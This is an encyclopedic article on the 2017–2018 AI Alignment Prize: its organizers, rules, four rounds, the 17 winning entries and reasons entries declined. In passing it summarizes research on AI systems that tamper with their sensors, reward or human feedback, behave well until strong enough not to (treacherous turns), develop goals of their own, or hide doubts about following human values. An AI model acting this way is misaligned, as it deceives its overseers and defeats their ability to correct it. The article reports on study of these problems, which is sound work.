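# The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 to 2018 on LessWrong

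## Who ran the prize, who paid, and how entries were judged

The AI Alignment Prize was a contest for publicly posted writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, mostly future ones smarter than humans, pursue the goals people want. It ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018, each with its own deadline, prize money and winners, and paid out $60,000 in total. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organized it, and Paul Christiano funded it.

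The organizers announced each round on LessWrong, a public discussion forum that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members write about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence, and much of the early argument about alignment took place there. Entrants could publish anywhere online, but many of the entries appeared on the forum, as did questions and answers about the rules.

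Mowshowitz was a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering who had run MetaMed, a medical research firm that closed in 2015. Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, had been commenting on Yudkowsky's essays for years. Christiano was the professional alignment researcher of the three. He finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, in 2017 and then went to work on alignment at the AI company OpenAI (Filan, 2021).

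In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) called AI alignment "difficult, important and under-studied" and said they wanted more and better work on it. In March 2018, while asking for entries to the second round, Mowshowitz added a second aim, raising the standing of ideas that people publish on their own blogs. He complained that people too easily assume that science advances through official papers in official journals and that blogging is just for fun. He wanted bloggers to take their own ideas seriously, and others to do the same when the ideas deserved it. His complaint had some basis, as one reader admitted under the post in which Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) named the first winners that it had never occurred to them that a blog post might count as an entry.

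Replying to a reader under the second-round results, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) posted that spring, Christiano described his long-term goal as a world where good alignment work is consistently funded and the people who do it have plenty of money. That helps explain why no round had a rule about whether the work would have appeared without the prize.

### The first set of rules

The total prize money for a round began at $5,000. The organizers promised to divide it among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place, at least $1,000 for second and at least $500 for anyone else. After paying these minimums, the judges would have had $1,500 left to distribute at their discretion if there were two winners, and nothing if there were five.

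An entry had to contain novel ideas about alignment, be the entrant's own writing, and first appear online between November 3 and December 31, 2017. It could be any length ("Important ideas can be short!"). Entrants had to leave a link in the comments or send an email by 9 p.m. Pacific time on December 31, and the organizers promised to award the money by January 15. One man thought he had to link to his entry rather than write it as a comment, so he revived a blog he had left idle for four years. Caspar Oesterheld, who later won one of the smaller awards, listed a relevant post of his from September but noted that it was ineligible because of its date.

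Technical and philosophical work qualified, as did strategic research on related social, economic or political questions. Mowshowitz and Slepnev excluded general AI research. They considered the dangers of existing machine learning systems also understudied, but would accept work on them only if it bore on smarter-than-human AI.

The organizers published no scoring scheme. They said openly that the judging was subjective, and Christiano had the final say. When a reader asked what the other two organizers did, the reply was "Organizing and judging", and that they might add more judges if things went well. The results posts list no additional judges. The lack of a scoring scheme made the contest easy to run and let the judges reward kinds of work that nobody had thought to list in advance, but it also left entrants unsure what to submit. One commenter could not tell what sort of writing the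 organizers wanted, and had at first missed the small link to Christiano's list of topics.

The prize was not affiliated with any organization. In the second-round thread, a reader asked about contributing in a tax-advantaged way, through an earmarked donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does alignment research. An organizer replied that the prize had no tie to MIRI or anyone else, saying "it's just us". The contest therefore couldn't use an institution's name or tax status, but its independence also meant that MIRI wasn't rewarding its own staff when MIRI researchers won, as they did in both of the first two rounds. The team behind LessWrong helped informally by spreading the news and featuring the first results on the site.

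The organizers settled much of the rest by answering readers' questions. When someone who worked on alignment professionally offered not to enter, to encourage newcomers, the organizers told them to submit because they did not want to exclude experts. Teams could enter. A person could submit any number of ideas, preferably in one package, but could win only once per round. A paper arguing that alignment is a smaller problem than people think could qualify, even if its reasons did not help solve the problem. An expanded version of an older post could also qualify, though Mowshowitz and Slepnev preferred self-contained entries because those that rely on many links to the author's earlier writing are hard to judge. They suggested that an entrant who wanted to keep revising after the deadline freeze a copy, in fairness to the others.

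One reader pointed out that because entries were public, late entrants could learn from earlier ones, so anyone who wanted to win had a reason to hold back ideas that the field would have benefited from seeing sooner. The reader suggested that Christiano announce that early entrants would get credit whenever a later entry built on their work, with the credit set so as to penalize neither entrant. The rules never addressed the problem, and no later round included a provision like this.

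### Four rounds and what changed between them

The table gives the organizers' own figures.

| Round | Entry period | Announced pool | Paid | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 to December 31, 2017 | $5,000 | $15,000 | over 40 | 6 |
| 2 | January 15 to March 31, 2018 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 37 | 5 |
| 3 | April 15 to June 30, 2018 | $10,000 | $10,000 | from 12 participants | 2 |
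| 4 | July 15 to December 31, 2018 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | | $35,000 | $60,000 | | 17 |

In the first round, the organizers broke their own rules in the entrants' favour by tripling the pool and naming six winners, when the announcement had allowed for at most five. They awarded one first prize of $5,000 and five prizes of $2,000 each, with no second place. From then on they described the pool as a minimum and guaranteed at least $5,000 for first place. When they opened the second round, they also promised to raise the total again if the entries surpassed expectations. They paid more than the minimum in the second and fourth rounds, and exactly what they had announced in the third. Over the whole contest, Christiano paid $25,000 more than the announcements had committed him to.

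The prize paid out $60,000 in total, although the LessWrong wiki page on the contest, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000. This appears to be an addition error, because the same sentence lists payouts of $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000, which add up to $60,000. The individual awards in the four results posts also add up to $60,000.

The wiki page also lists 12 "entries" for the third round, but the organizers had counted participants. In the second round, several people submitted three or four pieces each. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher who had won first prize in the first round, listed four posts and asked the judges to pick whichever they thought best, and they answered that they would accept them all as his entry. Other people's lists may or may not have been counted the same way in the total of 37. The third and fourth rounds are easier to compare, since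 each participant could submit only one entry in the fourth. These differences don't explain away the fall from over 40 to 10, but the drop between the second and third rounds may be somewhat less steep than it appears from the counts.

Apart from the money, the second round kept the rules of the first. For the third, Mowshowitz and Slepnev widened the publication window to include work published since January 1, 2018, three and a half months before the round opened, provided that nobody had submitted it to an earlier round. They gave no reason for the change. The first round had accepted work published up to December 31 and the second had accepted work from January 15, so work published in the first two weeks of January had been eligible for neither. The wider window let in that work, along with work from the first half of April and any from the early months of the year whose author had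 missed the deadline or not heard of the prize.

In the fourth round, the window again matched the entry period, which left a new gap in the first two weeks of July. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced the third-round results, they said entries had dropped, perhaps because two and a half months was too short, so the fourth round would run until the end of the year. They also asked each participant for a single entry, possibly in several parts, instead of a list of pieces on different topics. They did not explain this limit, but they were probably tired of the lists. Authors now had to choose their best work themselves, whereas before they could submit a quarter's output and leave the judges to find the best of it.

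### What the organizers told entrants

From the start, anyone who entered early could get comments from the organizers and improve the piece before the deadline. The organizers told Garrabrant that the easiest way to improve his post was to add simple real-world examples to each section. For the second and third rounds, they warned that a large number of entries might limit how much feedback they could give. By the fourth, with far fewer entries to read, they said they would try to respond to every early one.

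The organizers sent most of the feedback by private email, including to losing entrants who asked why they had lost. Readers also wanted to see the losing entries, and one asked for links to everything submitted in the first round. The organizers declined, replying that a large part of the prize's value came from drawing attention to the winners alone. Another reader objected that, with clear labels, a list could include every entry and still highlight the winners, which seems right. Anyone could already find the entries linked in the comments, but not those sent by email.

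After the first round, Slepnev noticed that he kept writing much the same email, so he turned it into a post, *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018). It compares alignment research to building a bridge across a river. On the near bank are materials that people understand, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. On the far bank are desire, empathy, comprehension and respect, which people only imagine they understand. These would be very useful for the bridge, but nobody knows how they work inside, and people can only reach them by first building the bridge from the near side. A proposal that begins by giving the AI empathy therefore takes for granted the part that needs explaining, which is how empathy works.

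Slepnev then argues that training a neural network to imitate human values would not remove the need to understand them, because an imitation can pass many tests and still be wrong in a way that matters. He cites adversarial examples (inputs crafted so that a trained system misreads them), treacherous turns (an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to have to) and nonsentient uploads (computer copies of people that act like the originals but experience nothing). He says the imitation has to behave correctly for the right reasons, and checking that requires knowing how the original works. He credits the argument to Yudkowsky, who had made it a decade earlier.

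One example of what he faced was a first-round entry that proposed filling a simulated world with AI agents of roughly human intelligence, watching them over long periods, and bringing the best of them into the real world, ideally "Someone on the level of Gandhi". The plan depends entirely on the assumption that agents who behave well under observation have good values, but it contains no account of what good values are or how an observer would recognize them.

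One commenter on the post defended designs that begin from the whole system. Software developers, the commenter wrote, can work from the bottom up, at the risk of building components that the final design never uses, or from the top down, at the risk of assuming components that nobody can build. A large project needs both. A rough design with unexplained boxes in it can help researchers see whether solving adversarial examples, for instance, would make it possible to build an aligned AI, and if not, what else would be missing. That helps them judge which problems deserve their time. In the commenter's view, an unexplained box is a weak objection to an early sketch unless the box looks as hard to build as the entire system. The commenter also thought that contests suited top-down work, because academic journals would publish bottom-up work anyway.

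Slepnev was not persuaded. He thought fundamental science was a better model than software, and gave the example of a programmer who tried to write a Sudoku solver using a fashionable development method, without knowing the standard search technique, and stopped after a few weeks of floundering. He said the commenter's write-up took several real steps at the start but then spent many pages on a software design that did not advance Slepnev's understanding of alignment at all, which was the criterion he used. He added that perhaps the organizers should tell contestants to advance the frontier of understanding "by one inch" instead of trying to solve all of alignment at once.

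Another commenter pointed out that "black box" can mean either a concept that nobody has explained or a trained model whose contents are unreadable but whose training method comes with proofs about how the model will behave. Slepnev's warning is strong against the first kind but much weaker against the second. Others in the thread accepted the distinction, and one of them took Slepnev to be warning only against boxes whose behaviour people can hardly reason about. Another reply was that the guarantees the commenter wanted were possible but very hard to get.

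The phrase "by one inch" was the closest the prize came to a published standard, and it appeared three days after the second round opened, too late to help first-round entrants. The judges had already been using a similar standard. One of the $2,000 awards in the first round went to John Maxwell for a plan to build a friendly AI. Mowshowitz and colleagues said they were not fans of the overall proposal, but they rewarded the philosophical ideas that came with it.

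## The winning entries and what they argued

Maxwell's award was one of 17. The table gives every winner, the winning work and the sum.

| Round | Winner | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scott Garrabrant | *Goodhart Taxonomy* | $5,000 |
| 1 | Tobias Baumann | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* | $2,000 |
| 1 | Vanessa Kosoy | Three posts on delegative reinforcement learning | $2,000 |
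| 1 | John Maxwell | *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration* | $2,000 |
| 1 | Alex Mennen | Posts on legibility to other agents and on learning the goals of simple agents | $2,000 |
| 1 | Caspar Oesterheld | A post and a paper on which decision theories AI designs produce | $2,000 |
| 2 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* | $5,000 |
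| 2 | Scott Garrabrant | LessWrong posts, including *Robustness to Scale* and *Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI* | $4,000 |
| 2 | Stuart Armstrong | *Resolving Human Values, Completely and Adequately* and other posts | $3,000 |
| 2 | Vanessa Kosoy | *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* | $2,000 |
| 2 | Alex Zhu | LessWrong posts, including *Reframing Misaligned AGI's* and *My Take on Agent Foundations* | $1,000 |
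| 3 | Vanessa Kosoy | *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* | $7,500 |
| 3 | Alexander Turner | *Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting* and *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* | $2,500 |
| 4 | Alexander Turner | *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* | $7,500 |
| 4 | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | *Embedded Agency* | $7,500 |
| 4 | Ryan Carey | *Addressing Three Problems with Counterfactual Corrigibility* | $2,500 |
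| 4 | Wei Dai | *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* | $2,500 |

The judges explained each award in the first three rounds in a sentence or two. Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* named the fourth-round winners without explanation. The winning entries range from a page of informal argument to 67 pages of mathematics, but many start from the same worry, that an AI will do very well at something slightly different from what people wanted.

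### When a measure replaces the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four ways this happens, with basketball as the running example.

In the regressional case, a score is partly skill and partly luck, so whoever picks the highest score also picks for luck. The choice is still a good one, but less good than the score makes it look. Suppose skill and luck are independent, follow bell curves of the same width, and add up to the score. Someone who scores 10 points above average is then only 5 points above average in skill, on average. In general, the expected distance from average skill is the distance from the average score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from skill, which here is one half.

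In the extremal case, which is worse, the processes that produce extreme values can differ from those that produce ordinary ones. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In the causal case, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. For example, practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller. The adversarial case involves a second party, such as a player who learns that a team selects for height and lies about his own. These problems need different remedies. A less noisy measure helps with the regressional case but may do nothing about the adversarial one.

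Mowshowitz and colleagues called Goodhart's law "impossible to forget once learned" and thought it very valuable to break it down in this new way. Another entrant, David Manheim, then worked with Garrabrant on a more formal version, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and submitted it to the second round along with a post applying the first three categories to AI. He kept the AI material out of the paper, partly because agreement on it had proved difficult and partly because he wanted readers outside the field. The paper won no prize, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used its four categories to discuss their results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one model's ratings as the true goal and trained other models to imitate them. When they optimized hard against an imitation, the true score rose at first and then fell.

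Everitt and Hutter studied the same problem in one well-defined kind of AI, a history-based Bayesian reinforcement learner. A reinforcement learner takes actions, receives observations and a numerical reward, and tries to maximize that reward. A history-based one decides from everything it has seen and done, and a Bayesian one assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them as evidence comes in. Such an agent can go wrong because its designers specified the wrong reward. Even with the right reward, it can go wrong by interfering with the sensors, with the process that computes the reward, or with the human feedback from which it learns what to value. Everitt and Hutter catalogued these sources of failure and matched them with possible remedies. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) praised the paper as detailed and rigorous, and for tying together much previous work.

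One of the remedies is decoupled data, which is information about the value of a situation that the agent can get without being in that situation. An agent that has corrupted its own feedback can then still learn from other sources that the feedback is false. A reader who posted notes on the paper under the results doubted that this solved the underlying problem. The reader argued that people could tell an agent about ordinary situations, and even tell it stories about unfamiliar ones, and it could still guess wrongly about a situation nobody mentioned, because its guess also depends on how it interprets the data, which decoupling does not settle.

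Everitt thanked the reader and promised to update the draft. In May 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter) listed the known safety problems for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability) and surveyed recent research on them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Everitt and Hutter wrote with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, returned to the tampering problems.

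Garrabrant's second-round posts concern what happens to a safety proposal when the AI's abilities change. *Robustness to Scale* (2018) sets out three requirements for a design. First, it should not depend on the AI being too weak to get around its restrictions. Second, it should fail gracefully if the AI is weaker than planned. Garrabrant's example is a system that takes only the actions it predicts humans would approve of. If its predictions are poor and build on one another, it can end up pursuing something close to random. Third, the design should not need its parts to be equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws, a much stronger suggester will find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. Garrabrant concedes that researchers might have to rely on systems that fail these tests, but wants them at least to know when they are doing so.

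He noted that he would rank his four posts by importance in exactly the reverse order of the readers' votes. The judges found each "a small but noticeable step forward". *Robustness to Scale*, the readers' favorite, has lasted best. The forum placed it among the best posts of 2018, and one reviewer said that asking how a design holds up under scaling was a "go-to" test for alignment proposals. Another doubted that people had learned the idea from the post, as it was already circulating in conversation, but valued having it written down. *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* compares the kinds of evidence people reason from, including abstract mathematical models. These models yield proofs, but often about agents that would need more computing power than the universe contains.

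Zhu's *Reframing misaligned AGI's* explains the problem of a well-meaning but mistaken AI in everyday terms. Zhu asks the reader to imagine hiring an assistant from an entirely different culture, who has no innate sense of pain or empathy, learned about human values from Wikipedia, and could easily overpower the employer. The assistant tries as hard as it can to do what the employer wants, but Zhu thinks the employer should run. A commenter objected that this assistant is only ignorant, which more intelligence would cure, and that the real danger is an AI that understands human values but doesn't share them. Zhu replied that he meant only systems trained to win human approval, and that such a system might do great damage before it was intelligent enough to get things right. The judges credited his posts with good framings and a surprising amount of good discussion. A LessWrong moderator who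 featured the post liked that it was short and concrete, but worried that in a field full of hard reading, simple analogies could become popular even when they mislead.

### Limits on what an AI changes

If nobody can write down everything people care about, one fallback is an AI that disturbs the world as little as possible while doing its job. Turner's third-round posts propose doing this through whitelisting, in which the designers specify which kinds of change are acceptable and the agent incurs a penalty for causing others, such as turning a vase into shards. Turner developed the idea for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and extended it as a statistics project. Demski then commented that its most damning failure was "clinginess", meaning that an agent designed to avoid change may also try to stop other people from changing things.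 Turner answered that comment in his second post, and the judges singled out the discussion generated by both posts.

Attainable utility preservation, which shared first prize in the fourth round, drops the list. It measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various other goals. In the form that Turner later published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, the agent maximizes

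R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] ÷ [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ is doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took the action and from then on pursued auxiliary goal i. The formula adds up the changes in these values relative to doing nothing, scales the sum, multiplies it by a weight λ that the designer chooses, and subtracts the result from the ordinary reward.

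Suppose a robot can reach its target quickly by shoving a crate into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, or more slowly by going around the crate. The quick route is worth 1.0 and the slow one 0.9. Two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Shoving the crate lowers them to 2 and 9, a total change of 9, which is divided by 20 to give a penalty of 0.45. Going around lowers one of them to 9, for a penalty of 0.05. With the penalty weight λ set to 1, the quick route scores 0.55 and the slow one 0.85, so the robot goes around without having been told that crates matter.

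Because the formula uses absolute values, gains count as much as losses, and an agent is also penalized for acquiring power it doesn't need for the task. In small grid worlds, the method avoided several kinds of side effect even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. But it depends on "doing nothing" being a sensible baseline, which is not guaranteed. The reader who annotated Everitt and Hutter's paper had raised this problem with default policies in general, arguing that if a working AI suddenly stops producing output, confused programmers will try to repair it, and an agent might take that as the normal state of the world.

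CHAI (2019) announced the award as a success for a former intern. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli showed that the method reduced side effects in SafeLife, a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life. SafeLife is still much simpler than a setting where an AI acts among people, which makes it far harder to estimate what the agent could achieve.

Kosoy's second-round post limits the AI in another way, by using a quantilizer. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human would take, and picks at random from the best tenth, say, rather than choosing the action that looks best. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the safe distribution, so the expected unforeseen harm is at most ten times as great. Kosoy extended this from single choices to sequences of decisions in a finite world.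 The judges welcomed a rigorous treatment of something that might reduce the drawbacks of extreme optimization. Kosoy's follow-up on how to compute such policies exactly appeared within weeks, and Shah (2018) listed it in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, which also reported the prize results.

### Learning what people value

Quantilizers and impact penalties still require someone to tell an AI what to do, and Armstrong worked on why this is hard. One of his second-round entries was a paper on inferring what people want from how they behave. Any behaviour can be explained by a set of preferences and a way of acting on them, and many such combinations fit equally well. A man who always takes the apple may be choosing what he likes or choosing what he hates. Armstrong proved that behaviour can't reveal a person's preferences without assumptions about what counts as rational, and that preferring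 simple explanations doesn't help, because the simplest ones are usually degenerate. His prize post proposed a way to turn contradictory and underdefined human values into something an AI could use. The judges called him very productive at finding ways that values can be underdefined and at suggesting workarounds.

Kosoy won all three of her prizes for work on one project, which she explains in her third-round agenda. She wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents good enough to state and then prove that a given AI will serve its user. Her main tool is regret, the difference between the reward an agent collects and what the best policy for its actual environment would have collected. If the best policy earns 900 over some period and the agent earns 850, its regret is 50. An agent counts as learning if its regret per step shrinks towards zero as the period grows.

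Standard proofs of this kind have limitations that matter for alignment. They usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, but the real world contains traps, which are irreversible mistakes that an agent can't learn to avoid by trial and error. Her first-round work on delegative reinforcement learning deals with traps by letting the agent hand a decision to a human adviser who knows how to avoid them, and she proves bounds on the agent's regret. She has published limits as well as successes, including a post that, according to MIRI, is titled *Why Delegative RL Doesn't Work for Arbitrary Environments*. Many proofs also assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, but the world is more complicated than any model the agent can hold.

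The judges considered performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other "obviously important" in the first round, but Kosoy won a first prize for her agenda. Mowshowitz and Slepnev found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. Above all, they liked that she explained why she was working on these problems, concretely enough for people to disagree with her. To address the problem of worlds too complicated to model, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism from 2020. In this approach, an agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one in the set. A later prize paid for further work on the agenda.

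### Agents that are part of the world

Most of this mathematics treats the agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* explains the problems with that assumption. They published it as a series of illustrated posts in autumn 2018, and a paper followed in February 2019. The paper describes a real agent as smaller than the world it has to model and made of parts that can change and "can work at cross purposes".

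Even simple choices become puzzling for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose such an agent must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, knows its own program, and decides by proving what would follow from each choice. It finds a proof that if it takes the $10 it will end up with nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true, because in logic an if-statement with a false first half is always true. For some natural designs, such a proof exists. An embedded agent gets only one choice, so it can't try both and compare the results as an agent outside its world could.

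Demski and Garrabrant sorted the difficulties into four groups: making decisions, modelling a world larger than oneself, handing a goal to a more capable successor, and keeping one's own parts from acquiring goals of their own. Goodhart's law comes up again in the third group, and the full text links to *Robustness to Scale*. The work surveys obstacles and solves few of them, so it is hard to judge by results. The fourth group had the clearest effect on later research. In 2019 Garrabrant, Evan Hubinger and others wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on when training might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own. Much of the field's vocabulary for the problem comes from that paper.

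In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu tried to explain the purpose of MIRI's theoretical research of this kind. His example was logical induction, MIRI's account of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Critics complained that the algorithm is far too slow to use. Zhu thought it mattered only as proof that the standard it meets is achievable, and that engineers might one day check whether a different system, even a neural network, meets the same standard. A commenter agreed with him about conceptual clarity but said that formal checking was not a main motive. The commenter said the chief benefit of the theory is "knowing what you're doing at all", and compared AI developers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had invented calculus.

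Three of the $2,000 awards in the first round went to work on how agents reason about one another or about predictions of themselves. Oesterheld asked which theory of rational choice an AI would follow if engineers built it by existing methods. The theories disagree in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the second. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's original announcement, Oesterheld explained that a system that chooses by prediction markets would follow evidential decision theory by default. His paper examines agents that seek an overseer's approval, where the outcome can depend on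 the overseer's decision theory as well as the agent's. The judges called his approach new.

Mennen proposed that an agent could make itself predictable to others by committing to a weaker system of reasoning, and in separate posts studied how to infer the goals of simple agents. The judges thought the first idea was neat and the work on goals was a potentially good step for real-world alignment. To counter blackmail, Baumann suggested giving an AI an extra, harmless goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size, and having it respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against people. A blackmailer would then have reason to threaten to make such a sphere, and little would be lost if the threat were carried out. The judges thought such failsafes were promising, and Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general version. Maxwell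 proposed having an AI generate its own ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. The judges liked the philosophy of this plan better than its overall design.

### The people in charge

Two awards in the last round concerned the humans who are supposed to correct an AI. Carey wrote about corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, and about problems with one way of obtaining it. In a later comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), he said that corrigibility "is not quite what we need for a safety guarantee" and instead recommended shutdown instructability, which begins with simply obeying an instruction to shut down. He had developed this idea in a paper with Everitt, another winner of the AI Alignment Prize. Others still pursue corrigibility. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*,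 the manager of a new Corrigibility Research Fund describes a plan to give away between $50,000 and $150,000 in one round. The upper figure is two and a half times what the AI Alignment Prize paid in total.

In his two posts, Wei Dai argues that humans have safety problems too. People's values may be sound only in familiar circumstances, so an AI that faithfully gives them new powers and choices could corrupt those values by accident, and a hostile AI could do it on purpose. The question remains open, and in December 2025 *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raised a related problem in the AI itself. An AI trained to be certain that it should follow human values might suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on this, or come to doubt it and hide its doubt.

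### How concentrated the awards were

Fourteen people won, and three of them received most of the money. Garrabrant won or shared $16,500, Kosoy won $11,500 and Turner won $10,000. Their eight awards, out of 17, totaled $38,000 of the $60,000 and included four of the five first prizes. Excluding Demski's half of the *Embedded Agency* prize, the three received $34,250, or 57 percent of the total.

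The awards also clustered around MIRI. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Armstrong won or shared $31,000 over the whole contest, and when MIRI reported the second-round results, it described Garrabrant as its research fellow and the other two as its associates. The judges listed affiliations only in the first two rounds, where the three winners marked as unaffiliated (Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu) received $5,000 of the $30,000.

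Some repeat winners were inevitable because past winners could enter again, the field was tiny, and the judges chose among a dozen people or fewer in the last two rounds. Turner is the main exception to the pattern of established names. He entered the third round with work that had begun as an internship application and a class project, took second prize, and shared first prize half a year later.

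## Why entries fell and how much new work the prize caused

The first round drew over 40 entries, the second 37, the third 12 and the fourth 10. The average payout per entry rose each round, from about $375 to $405, $833 and finally $2,000. The table also shows the announced pool divided by the number of entries, because entrants could count only on that pool. The figures in the first row are based on exactly 40 entries, and those in the third on the number of participants.

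| Round | Entries per month | Announced pool per entry | Paid per entry | Awards per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | $125 | $375 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | $270 | $405 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | $833 | $833 | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 40 |

Because the last round was much longer than the others, the monthly pace fell even more steeply than the totals, by about nine-tenths.

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the final winners, someone who worked on the LessWrong site commented that they had never entered because they guessed an entry with a real hope of winning would take about a month. At 160 hours, the average entry earned about $2.30 an hour in the first round and $12.50 in the fourth, while a fourth-round first prize came to $47 an hour. Turner's account roughly supports the guess. He worked on whitelisting for 5 to 10 hours a week, on and off, over a few months, which comes to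 between 65 and 130 hours if that means three months. His second post took only about 13 hours, with five spent finding the solution, three formalizing it and five making it look nice.

The averages don't describe any one entrant's prospects. Garrabrant could expect far more than the average and a first-time author far less. Nobody knew in advance how many rivals there would be or how much the organizers would pay. The hourly figure means little for people who entered work they had written for other reasons, since entering took them only a few minutes. Still, entries fell even as the money per entry rose more than fivefold.

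### Why people stopped entering

After the third round, the organizers' first guess was that entries had fallen because two and a half months was too short (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The fourth round gave people five and a half months and drew fewer entries. The guess was already doubtful when they made it, because the third round had accepted work published since January, which made nearly six months of work eligible. One person did miss even the longer deadline and was hoping for a fifth round.

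Weak publicity may also have reduced entries. In March 2018, with several weeks of the second round left, Mowshowitz wrote that entries were arriving more slowly than in the first. He admitted that the organizers hadn't made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with more money. But 37 entries had arrived by the deadline, hardly fewer than in the first round, so either his reminder worked or people waited until the end. Publicity may have mattered later, as one commenter had forgotten about the prize until the closing announcement.

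Slepnev's explanation was that novelty attracted many people to the first couple of rounds and then wore off. Mowshowitz had also worried about this in March. The timing fits, but novelty alone doesn't explain much without a reason why a new contest appealed to people. Part of the reason may be that they already had unfinished work. Garrabrant had kept a fifth of *Goodhart Taxonomy* in his drafts folder for months, and a second-round entrant expanded an article on self-deception from about two pages. The early rounds would have used up years of such material, leaving less for later ones.

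Another commenter thought that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered early, then gave up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write. That figure is only the drop in entries between the first and last rounds, and it doesn't account for early winners who didn't return. But the commenter had felt this discouragement in the second round, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only reason for doing the work.

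One person suggested that entries fell because people disliked competing with experienced researchers who already had funding. A second agreed, saying that submitting had come to feel pointless because the winners would mostly be established people who would have done the work anyway. A third shared the impression but admitted never having felt part of the intended audience.

Professionals had taken part from the start, so their presence alone can't explain why people left when they did, but they had become more visible by then. When Mowshowitz and colleagues named the first winners, a reader wrote that the prize had spurred them to put real effort into alignment. They were confident that money was not the reason. They guessed that amateurs took the prize as a sign that "Serious Real Researchers" wanted to hear from them. This had only sunk in when they saw that one of the winners was someone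 they had once argued with on the forum and considered an equal. Two unaffiliated winners shared $4,000 in that round. In the next, first prize went to researchers from the Australian National University and DeepMind, and the only unaffiliated winner got the smallest award, $1,000. Entries dropped steeply right after that. The evidence is limited, but this explanation fits the timing better than the others do.

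Slepnev also thought the prize was too small in both money and prestige. He believed people usually won't work for a mere chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large", which would cause other problems. He thought ten times the money might revive the contest but would mostly attract bad entries. A commenter replied that nobody had tried larger sums seriously enough to know, and that a small prize doesn't explain a decline. The second point is right, because the guaranteed first prize and the announced pool both doubled after the first round. Low stakes may explain why the contest never became large, but it was most popular in the first round, when the stakes were lowest.

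Prestige is harder to measure. After the second round, Everitt told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that winning was inspiring and agreed with Maxwell that recognition matters more than the money. Entrants who lost got little recognition, since the organizers publicized only the winners. Comments from readers could also be scarce. One reader regretted leaving so few on the first-round entries, explaining that they were so long and serious that commenting seemed to require a block of time.

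### Would the numbers have recovered?

One commenter argued that the number of entries should level off on its own, because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. Some economic models of contests work this way. *Crowdsearch* (2023) describes one in which people enter until the expected benefit equals the cost. Suppose everyone has the same chance at a $10,000 pool and an entry takes $500 worth of effort. Twenty people will enter. If only ten do, each can expect $1,000, and others have a reason to join.

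Slepnev replied that the money wasn't a strong enough incentive for this to work. He thought prestige was a stronger one, but that it fell with the number of entries, which would lead to still fewer entries the next time. Economists have studied this kind of feedback. *Crowdsearch* contrasts its approach with a 2013 model by Ghosh and Ligett in which participation encourages more participation. In such a process, a drop in participation can also lead to further drops.

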